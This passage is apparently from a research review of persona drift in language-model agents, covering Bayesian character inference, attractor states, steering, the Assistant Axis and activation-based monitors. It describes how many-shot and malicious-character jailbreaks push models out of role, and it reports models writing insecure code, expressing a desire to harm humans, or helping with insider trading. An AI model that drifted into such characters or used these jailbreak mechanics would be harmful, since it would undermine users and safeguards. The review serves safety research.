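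Taken literally, the slope of −2.444 contradicts the paper's thesis. Each departure from 17.6 would lead to one 1.44 times as large on the other side, and after five turns the swing would be six times its original size. Repeated rewriting can produce real alternation. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. The versions alternated between two clusters of similar wordings, even when the researchers switched models or prompts between rounds. But those cycles were stable, whereas the fitted line describes swings that keep growing. A simpler explanation for the slope is that the line was fitted to only seven noisy points.

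The estimated levels are also erratic. The paper reports that they consistently fall with reminders, but the level for LLaMA-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The fitted level for GPT-4.1's divergence from itself is 1.8, although the paper elsewhere puts that divergence below 0.05.

The theory has its own problem. For an average reminder strength δ̄ and some λ between 0 and 1, the paper states the bound

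|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

As t grows, the term with λᵗ vanishes. If reminders are stronger than noise, so that δ̄ exceeds ε, the right-hand side becomes negative, and the bound fails because a distance can't be negative. If D* is the level without reminders, the minus sign before δ̄ should be a plus, because reminders move the divergence away from that level. In any case, setting λ below 1 assumes that departures shrink, so the bound can't be evidence that they do.

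None of this proves that the agents had no memory. Short series make persistence look lower than it is, and so does measurement error, as in the two-mode chain. In the invented example above, the true persistence is 0.8, but a regression on the judge's raw scores would give about 0.33 even with unlimited data. Dongre and colleagues fitted their line to the measured divergence without correcting for such errors.

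A flat divergence is also ambiguous, because GPT-4.1 was given the same conversation, including the tested model's slips. If those slips made GPT-4.1 drift too, both models could drift while the divergence between them stayed flat. Two models with different writing habits can also diverge a lot while both follow the rules.

The experiments still show that divergence did not grow out of control over these few turns, even as conflicting requests accumulated, and that customers who received reminders got better scores from the judge. They don't demonstrate a restoring force. To test for one, a researcher could push an agent out of its role, stop pushing, and count the turns it takes to return.

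### Plateaus in other experiments

Other studies also find that drift levels off. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models for yes-or-no verdicts on items such as code and forum comments. Each item followed 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. This history shifted verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and by the same amount after 5 turns as after 50. Temkit notes that this fits the account of Dongre and colleagues. However, 90% of the earlier answers were the same in every history, whatever its length, so the push may have been as strong at 5 turns as at 50.

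*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Models drafted research proposals under fixed constraints while the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. A judge scored two of the models turn by turn. Gemini Flash-Lite stretched or broke a constraint in 42% of its proposals at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5, so most of the increase came between the first two turns. GPT-5.4 did not show a similar jump.

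Complexity, by contrast, rose across both models by 1.13 points on a 0–4 scale at turn 2 and by another 0.51 by turn 5. An agent can therefore settle on one measure while still changing on another. The models could also restate the constraints almost perfectly when asked, which counts against Dongre and colleagues' explanation that the push comes from "imperfect memory".

In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, the early shift declined mildly at later checkpoints. Shuffled sessions and text from unrelated sessions produced similar shifts. When the software replaced older text with a summary, the score changed by only 0.03 on average across 169 such events. These results suggest that the level depends on the kind of text in the context, not on how the conversation developed. They are consistent with a resting level but show no sign of a gradual pull towards one.

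*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) takes the opposite position on conceptual grounds. It argues that drift can slow but cannot reverse unless someone clears the context, because the text from before a correction stays there and can affect later replies. The old text does stay, but LLaMA-3.1-8B went back under its word limit with its overlong answers still in the context, so behaviour at least can reverse.

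The clearest estimates of both a resting level and persistence are for mood. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) fitted a baseline and a decay parameter to models' reported moods. Every model had a higher baseline than the human comparison group, and the baselines did not differ significantly between model versions. Past outcomes affected GPT-4.1's reported mood for longer than GPT-3.5's. A model's state can therefore have both a resting level and real persistence, though reporting a mood is quite different from keeping to a role.

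### Where models settle when they talk to each other

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. A resting level is the simplest kind. The best-known example in language models is the "spiritual bliss" state of Claude Opus 4. In long conversations with each other, copies of the model kept turning to consciousness and mysticism. Anthropic called this "a remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" in a passage that Nautilus reprinted. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes more practical habits in GPT 5.2. Two copies of that model ended up refining version 3.1 of a "Growth Contract".

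*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports a more controlled study. Two agents, assigned opposite sides, debated one of 20 topics for 20 turns. Seven models debated copies of themselves and one another. An eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, debated only itself, for 10 turns. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers, subtracted the average embedding for its topic, and compared where the conversations ended.

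Models that debated themselves started in a shared region and moved apart. To show that each ended in a region of its own, the researchers took the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest rival, and divided it by the spread of the model's own replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and the paper treats anything above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the sum of their spreads, W₁ and W₂, plus the squared distance d² between their centres:

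score = (W₁ + W₂ + d²) / W₁ = 1 + (W₂ + d²) / W₁

The score is always at least 1. Two identical clouds of points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower.

Repeated debates provide better support for this view. When the researchers reran some of the debates with different random seeds, the new runs ended in similar regions to the originals. Models also still separated when neither agent had a side to defend. On a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, the final replies scored 0.07 when grouped by model and −0.03 when grouped by topic. The clustering by model was weak, but far stronger than with random labels.

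The agents' opinions best fit the idea of a resting level. After each turn, the agents rated statements about the topic from 1 to 5. When they had no assigned sides, each model's average rating levelled off at its own value. Grok 4.1's average stayed supportive, while Claude Haiku's stayed below the midpoint.

The debates also show drift from a role. Although the agents had to argue opposite sides, a judge's agreement score, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones. Some GPT agents that were supposed to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok kept an extreme stance.

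Several results count against a single resting point. For five of the eight models, final replies on different topics were further apart than the opening ones, and conversations kept moving away from their original topic. If every conversation approached the same point, the final replies should have been closer together. Even Claude Opus 4 did not always end up on the same topic. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a third-party summary of later tests by Anthropic, consciousness was its most common topic but accounted for only about 35% of 200 conversations.

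The conversation partner also affects where a model's replies end up. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. The figure was 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano and −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. A resting level estimated with one partner may therefore be wrong for another.

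### Giving an agent a state with inertia

Some designers build the dynamics themselves instead of looking for a resting level. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model an external mood made of three numbers: valence (how positive it is), arousal and dominance. After each turn, a word-list program estimated the mood of the latest exchange. The software then updated the stored mood and described it in the next prompt.

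Let fₜ be the stored mood and f̂ₜ the program's latest estimate. The simpler update rule was a running average with weight α on the latest estimate. The other rule added a velocity hₜ, so that the mood kept moving in the direction it was already going:

hₜ₊₁ = μhₜ + (1 − μ)(f̂ₜ − fₜ)

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + hₜ₊₁

A larger μ means more inertia. Subaharan ran the same 25-turn philosophical conversation five times under each condition. The user turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Recovery meant valence becoming positive again after its lowest point. Hysteresis was the gap between the path down and the path back up.

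| Condition | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored mood, no inertia | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Inertia μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Inertia μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Subaharan concludes that a persistent state makes recovery reliable and that too much inertia prevents recovery. The comparison between the first two rows doesn't support the claim about persistence, because the experiment set α to 1. That reduces the simpler rule to fₜ₊₁ = f̂ₜ, so the stored mood was only the previous turn's estimate. The difference between the rows probably came from telling the model its mood. Without a stored mood, valence also stayed near zero throughout, which left little to recover from.

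The effect of inertia largely follows from the formula. If the estimate holds steady at some value c, the distance dₜ = fₜ − c obeys

dₜ₊₁ = 2μdₜ − μdₜ₋₁

This is a damped oscillation around c whose amplitude is multiplied by √μ each turn. A full swing takes about 14 turns at μ = 0.8 and 28 at μ = 0.95, which is longer than the whole conversation. Deep troughs and overshoots are therefore inherent in these dynamics.

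Subaharan's rules also have no fixed resting level, because the mood always moves towards the latest estimate. Similarly, in the crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026), the language model picks a target mood every three seconds, and the software moves the stored mood part of the way there. *Sentipolis* (2026) is closer to the view in this section, because its agents' emotions fade with a set half-life. An agent meant to return to its role after a hostile exchange would need a similar pull towards a level that the conversation can't change.

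## The view that the hidden state is a belief about which character is speaking

Modes and resting levels describe how an agent's behaviour moves over a conversation, but they don't explain why an agent that has once sounded like a hotel clerk should be more likely to do it again. One explanation is that a model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training, because predicting text well requires inferring from the text so far who is writing. Each turn of a conversation is then evidence about which character is producing the agent's replies, and drift is a shift of probability from the assigned character to another.

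"Belief" here means only the probability distribution over characters that the model's predictions imply. Marks and colleagues treat later training as evidence that updates this distribution. Training the model to answer message x with reply y raises the probability of characters who would give that reply and lowers the probability of the others. Training still leaves a distribution over characters, so the conversation can keep changing it. Their example is the many-shot jailbreak, a prompt full of exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. On this account, the jailbreak works because the exchanges are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

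### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that training text comes from a mixture of characters. Character c has weight w(c) and writes the text x₁, …, xₜ with probability p(x₁, …, xₜ | c). By Bayes' rule, the probability that c is the writer is

p(c | x₁, …, xₜ) = w(c) p(x₁, …, xₜ | c) / Σ w(c′) p(x₁, …, xₜ | c′)

where the sum runs over all characters c′. To predict the next message, the model averages the characters' predictions, using these probabilities as weights.

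With only two characters, the assigned role and a rival, it is easier to work with log odds. Let ℓₜ be the natural logarithm of the rival's probability divided by the role's. Each message adds one term:

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + log [p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, rival) / p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, role)]

The term is positive if the rival was more likely to write that message. The rival's probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓₜ)).

In the hotel example, the role is a customer and the rival is a clerk. Suppose the log odds of the clerk start at −6, a probability of 0.2%, and every message is four times as likely to come from a clerk as from a customer. Each message then adds log 4, or 1.39, to the log odds. The clerk's probability is 14% after three messages, 39% after four and 72% after five. The evidence arrives at a constant rate, but the behaviour hardly moves at first and then changes within about two turns, so steady accumulation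 can look like a switch between modes.

In the linear state-space model's terms, ℓₜ has a persistence of 1, so a departure lasts until contrary evidence cancels it. The arithmetic resembles that of hidden Markov filtering, but the belief is the model's rather than the monitor's. The model also treats the character as fixed for the whole text, whereas hidden Markov filtering allows the agent's mode to change.

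### Inferring a concept from examples

The mathematics comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, such as the format of a short biography. In their theory, each training document has one concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model that generates the words. The account of drift replaces the concept with a character.

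A prompt made of examples is odd text, because real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can identify the concept anyway. As the number of examples grows, the model's predictions become as accurate as they would be if the concept were given. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the concept occurs in it. It also assumes that the separator between examples, such as a line break, is about equally likely under every concept, and that each example begins roughly as text normally does after a separator. Finally, it assumes that the concept allows every transition between hidden states.

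The remaining condition is that the concept must be distinguishable from each rival:

Σ KLⱼ > ε_start + ε_delim

KLⱼ is the divergence between the two concepts' predictions for the j-th word of an example, and the sum is over the example's words. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins. Longer examples help because they contain more words per join.

The researchers then trained small models on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but not when all the training text came from a single concept. The models also failed on concepts absent from training. If the same holds for characters, an agent can drift only into characters it learned in training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Order would make no difference if the examples were independent evidence,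 so simply adding up the evidence from each example fails even on data designed to fit the theory.

### How much text brings out a rare character

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the mixture to unwanted behaviour. They split the model's distribution into a badly behaved part P₋ with a small weight w and a well-behaved part P₊:

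P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊

They proved that if w is above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋. A sufficient length for that prompt, in sentences, is

(1/β)(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β is the least evidence that a sentence from P₋ gives on average and ε is the remaining gap in behaviour. With w at one in a million, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, four sentences are enough. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer raises that to only five.

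The theorem assumes that sentences from P₋ keep supplying that much evidence however long the text becomes, and that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt. Any distribution can be split in two, but a real model's distribution may have no split that meets these conditions. The theorem also shows only that a prompt eliciting the bad behavior exists. The proof builds this prompt by sampling from P₋, and ordinary users may never write anything like it.

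Wolf and colleagues extended the result to system prompts and conversations by also assuming limits on how much evidence a sentence gives and how much that amount varies. Under these assumptions, the contrary text must grow in proportion to the length of the system prompt and of the agent's well-behaved replies. A refusal, for example, is evidence of a character who refuses. An agent that has kept to its role for 50 turns should therefore be harder to push out of it than one that has just started, which is a reason to doubt that long conversations are inherently risky.

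In an exact Bayesian model that samples replies at the probabilities it predicts, a slip makes further slips more likely, but the agent's own slips can't raise the average rate of drift. Suppose the probability that the clerk is speaking is 10%, and that a clerk would use a clerk-like phrase in 60% of replies and a customer in 10%. The agent will then use one in 15% of its replies. If it does, the clerk's probability rises to 40%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 4.7%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by how often they happen, is still 10%. A few conversations move far from the role while most settle deeper into it. The average decline that Li and colleagues measured must therefore have come from messages that the model would not have predicted, such as the partner's, or from some departure from Bayes' rule.

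Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a real P₋, so they substituted a copy of the model fine-tuned to be disagreeable. About three sentences from the copy were enough to shift the original, close to the length they had estimated from the fitted parameters. A default system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence.

The fitted β was five times as large in the chat model as in the version before chat training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, so that less text is needed to bring it out. If they are right, later training changes both the starting belief and the weight of each piece of evidence, and an analyst can't apply one model's estimates to another.

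### Training as evidence about the Assistant

Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence for characters from training rather than conversation. They cite experiments in which narrow training changed a model broadly. One model learned to write insecure code and then expressed a desire to harm humans. Another learned archaic names for birds and began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by answering that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if training raises the probability the model gives to the kind of person who would write such text. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, writing it was no longer a sign of malice, and the broad change disappeared.

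They also cite evidence from inside GPT-4o, where the activation pattern that most strongly controls this broad misbehaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the initial training text. This suggests that the new training brought out an existing character instead of creating a new one.

In the comments under the post by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that stayed friendly after learning to write it would also have seemed to fit. A co-author replied that the code looked malicious, and that nobody could have used the theory to explain the opposite result for the bird names. The reader admitted that the bird result was harder to explain away but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.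 This demand is reasonable, because an account that can assign a character to any behaviour after the fact is not much use for forecasting drift.

Marks and colleagues concede several limits to this view. They think it is too strong to say that later training only reweights existing characters. Later training also creates some new internal features, although in one study these were under 1% of the total. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before later training, the model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances over many versions of this test. If the model were only predicting text, the Assistant's preferences should not affect a coin flip in the user's message.

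Models can also stop playing any character. When asked to repeat one word many times, some eventually produce text that resembles raw training data. A monitor would have no rival character to detect in this kind of drift. In its short summary, *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the account captures an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less confident that the account is complete or will hold as later training becomes longer and more intensive.

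### Belief states inside small transformers

If a model infers who is writing, its activations should carry that belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in a setting where they could calculate the correct ones. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of symbols from hidden Markov models with three to five states. For each string, they computed the probability an ideal observer would assign to each possible current state. They then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to those probabilities.

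One source had three hidden states. Its correct beliefs, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The linear map recovered this fractal from the 64 activations at the network's last layer, and it still worked when the researchers fitted it to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the shape did not come from the map alone.

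For another source, there were 36 distinct beliefs, and the network represented them differently even though many give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between its representations matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched differences in next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this pattern only when they combined activations from all layers. If chat models work the same way, a belief about the speaker could shift several turns before the replies change, and a monitor that reads only the replies would miss that shift.

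The experiment shows that learning to predict the next symbol can produce belief states, but not that a chat model has beliefs about characters. The researchers wrote the list of hidden states for their toy sources themselves, and nobody has such a list for human writers. They expect natural language to need more states than the activations have dimensions, so a model could store only a compressed belief. They also did not test whether the network computes its beliefs by Bayesian updating.

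Shai and colleagues suggest that different users are like separate sources, so a model has to infer both who is writing and what state that writer is in. On this view, modes and characters are compatible. An agent playing a moody customer could change mode while still playing the same customer, and a monitor should not count that change as drift.

### Predicting when a character takes over

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a formula and fitted it to chat models. After N examples of a character's behaviour, the log odds that the model behaves like that character are

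log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the starting log odds, before any examples or steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples, where γ sets its strength and α discounts later examples. If α is 0, every example counts equally, as independent and equally informative examples would. The researchers included the discount because earlier studies had found that evidence in a prompt accumulates more slowly than it would if every example counted equally.

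The first term covers steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. The vector is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of text. Its magnitude is m, and a is the effect of one unit of magnitude. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior, meaning that it shifts the log odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contains.

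The character takes over when the log odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, and no steering, N* is (6/1.5)² = 16 examples. A steering term of +3 reduces it to (3/1.5)² = 4.

| Examples | Probability of the character, no steering | Probability of the character, steering term +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
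| 9 | 18% | 82% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% |
| 25 | 82% | 99% |

With no examples, the steered model still behaves normally 95% of the time, so a quick check would find little wrong. But it changes character after only a quarter as many examples as the unsteered model needs.

The main experiments used five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the user asked whether the agent would say a given statement, and the agent answered yes or no as the character would. Half of the statements called for yes and half for no, so always giving the same answer would not have worked. The researchers measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer a new question in character, across a range of steering magnitudes.

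They fitted the four constants to average behaviour and predicted the results for magnitudes they had left out. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and actual crossover points at 0.97. The correlation for crossover points was also 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B as well, but that model began to match the characters after only a few examples, so greater capability evidently doesn't make a role more stable.

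The formula has a limited range. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, and in Phi-4-mini steering had no clear effect at all. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, since predictions that were all double the true values would still correlate perfectly with them.

The results are good evidence that examples and steering add up in log odds, but weaker evidence that the model holds a belief about a character. The same formula also fitted a task that involved no character, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, with a correlation of 0.96. The formula seems to describe how models pick up patterns from examples in general, and taking on a character may be one case of that.

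### From lists of examples to conversations

A list of consistent yes-or-no answers is very different from a normal conversation. The experimenter writes the agent's earlier replies, every reply points to the same character, and all the questions have the same form. In a real conversation, most turns give little evidence about who is speaking. For example, a booking agent that reads back a room number could be speaking as a clerk or as a careful customer.

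In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) moved from lists to ordinary prose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reversed when he rescued them. A linear map predicted the ratings, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, from activations recorded while the model read the story without being asked about emotions.

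The ratings did not follow a simple curve as the number of sentences, N, increased. One sentence could matter more than the ten before it, so N is a poor measure of evidence in free text. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. These side effects tended to be larger between emotions that lay close together in the model's ratings. A formula with only one target character and "everything else" can't represent them. An operator who steered an agent away from one unwanted character might push it towards a similar one.

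These ratings describe a story's mood, not beliefs about who is writing. A mood changes as the plot moves on, whereas the speaker is supposed to stay the same. The study shows that a model can track a changing quantity through free text, which is only part of what the account of drift requires.

Another objection is that turns in a conversation are not independent. The sum of log odds allows for this, because each term depends on all the earlier text. If an agent has already apologised nine times, a tenth apology is predictable under either character and adds almost nothing. Scoring each message separately and adding the scores would ignore this dependence. The discount α corrects for repetition only on average. In the invented case, the first example adds 1.5 to the log odds and the sixteenth adds 0.19, but in a real conversation the sixteenth message could be the first informative one.

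Results from longer histories are harder to reconcile with the idea that evidence accumulates. In Temkit's experiment, 50 turns of one-sided history shifted verdicts no more than 5 turns did. With α = 0.5, ten times as many examples should have given about three times as much evidence, and roughly three times the shift if the verdicts started near even. An α close to 1 would make the expected shifts nearly equal, but only because later turns would then add almost no evidence.

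Changes of topic pose a similar problem for this account. A belief about who is speaking should persist when the subject changes, yet most of the persistence that Simhi and colleagues measured disappeared when they shuffled the questions. Defenders could reply that the belief is narrower, for instance that this speaker refuses questions about weapons. But if every topic can have its own character, the account makes far fewer predictions about when an agent will leave its role.

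## The view that the state can be read inside the network

The other three views infer the hidden state from what the agent writes. But the role a model is playing also seems to show up as a position in its activation space. If so, a monitor that can run the model's weights has far less to infer. It can measure the position at every turn and raise an alarm when it moves too far.

### Directions, projections and probes

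A model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token's activation h is a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many features of a text, such as sentiment or sycophancy, correspond roughly to directions in this space. The stronger the feature, the further the activation lies in that direction.

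If v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction, that distance is the projection

p = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

With only two dimensions, h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) give a projection of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages, as already described for steering vectors. Another is to train a linear probe, a logistic regression that learns weights w and a constant b from labelled examples, so that 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)) estimates the probability of the label. Both take little compute to use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model has computed the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

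### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and four colleagues mapped the roles that three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They listed 275 characters, from editors and consultants to ghosts and hives, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which made 1,200 answers per character. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work.

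A judge then marked whether each answer played the character fully, partly or not at all. For each character, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the full performances to get one role vector, and did the same for the partial performances. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next direction at right angles to it, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variation among the role vectors. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' scores on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models.

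The researchers also recorded the default Assistant, meaning the model with no system prompt or with one telling it to be itself. On the first component, it lay only 3% of the range from the nearest edge, compared with 27% to 50% on the other nine components they checked. Roles apparently differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

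v = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully played role vectors)

At the middle layer, the difference vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. The researchers recommend using the difference vector because the first component might capture something else in another model.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they steered the models along it. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama and Gemma began writing mystical prose when they were steered further.

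A second test used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign a malicious character and then ask for harmful help. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of them. Steering towards the Assistant cut that rate significantly, mostly because the models redirected the request to something harmless. Fitting modes and resting levels to transcripts can't provide this kind of causal evidence. But the test shows only that moving a model along the axis can change its role, and a model that drifts without steering might do so in some other way.

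### Movement during conversations

The researchers next tested the models in conversations about coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI, with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 taking turns as the simulated user. Each topic had five invented users with 20 subjects apiece, for a total of 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The model under test had no system prompt, so its role was the provider's default. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations in its reply and projected the average onto the axis.

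In coding and writing the models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations they moved well towards the other end, whichever model played the user. Messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature were typical of those before low readings. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept it near the Assistant. (The latest message predicted the position so well that it is fair to ask whether the model carries any state forward.)

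The published curves are averages, so, like those from Li and colleagues, they can't show whether an individual conversation slid or jumped.

The finding about coding also needs qualifying, because Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. Those sessions were much longer, and the drift appeared in answers to unrelated questions. A model could look like the Assistant while fixing a bug and still answer a question about itself out of role.

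One case study in *The Assistant Axis* is close to the resting-level test suggested earlier, in which a researcher pushes an agent out of its role and waits. A jailbreak prompt cast Qwen as an information broker who arranges insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had complied with every earlier harmful request.

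The researchers call this an "Assistant attractor". But when the user stopped pushing, they also switched to the kind of questions that keep a model near the Assistant, so the questions themselves may have pulled it back.

### How position relates to harm

To relate position to harm, the researchers combined each of the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, which made 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. The share of harmful replies in the second turn tended to be higher when the position after the first turn was further from the Assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

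Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Each share is also an average over 440 requests, so position must predict any single reply less well. The content of the role matters too. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

However, the errors are lopsided. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, while those far from it sometimes did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 conversations are near the Assistant end and 2 of those turn harmful, while 100 are far from it and 20 of those do. An alarm on every distant conversation would catch 20 of the 22 harmful ones, but 80 of its 100 alarms would be false. Distance from the Assistant end therefore indicates risk well enough to choose which conversations a person or a judge should read, but it is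 much too inaccurate for cutting conversations off automatically.

### Activation capping

Constant steering can make a model less capable, so the researchers devised a lighter intervention, activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5 and a projection of 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. With a projection of 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) more naturally calls this operation a floor and reserves "cap" for a limit from above.

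The best results came from capping eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama. The threshold was the 25th percentile of projections over the answers used to map the roles, which is roughly the default Assistant's average. The percentile is presumably counted from the Assistant end, because otherwise most role-playing answers would be more Assistant-like than that average. Harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's own summary of the work gives a reduction of roughly 50%. There was no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

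The researchers seem to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that produced the result, which would make it somewhat optimistic. Because the threshold is at about the Assistant's average, capping must raise many ordinary activations, although Anthropic's summary describes it as acting only when activations leave the normal range.

The replayed conversations are a more relevant test for drift. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had awakened Qwen's consciousness, and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it responded to the same user messages by hedging and encouraging healthier behaviour. This was one of a handful of case studies, so it shows that capping can work on slow drift but not how often it does.

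### Persona vectors and task drift

The method builds on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that computing a persona vector requires only a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy. The model answers questions under prompts that encourage the trait and under prompts that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. *The Assistant Axis* credits Chen and colleagues with showing that these vectors can also detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning.

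The Assistant Axis gives a single distance, whereas a set of persona vectors can show what has changed. An agent that has become flattering needs a different correction from one that has become hostile. Leins and colleagues found that reminders worked best when they named the behaviour that had slipped, so this detail could be valuable.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, applied the idea to live chats with Llama-3.1-8B. They built vectors for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and displayed a score for each at every turn:

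s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the activation at the last token of the user's message and ‖v‖ is the length of the trait vector. Dividing by ‖v‖² expresses the score in units of that vector, which makes traits with vectors of different lengths easier to compare. The score is computed just before the reply begins, so the display can warn the user in advance.

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues wrote system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores followed the requested level closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. This shows that the vectors can be used to detect an instruction in the system prompt, which is easier than detecting that a model has stopped following one. In a study with 246 people, participants who saw the display were better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour. The version that updated at every turn beat a static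 one by about a third of a standard deviation.

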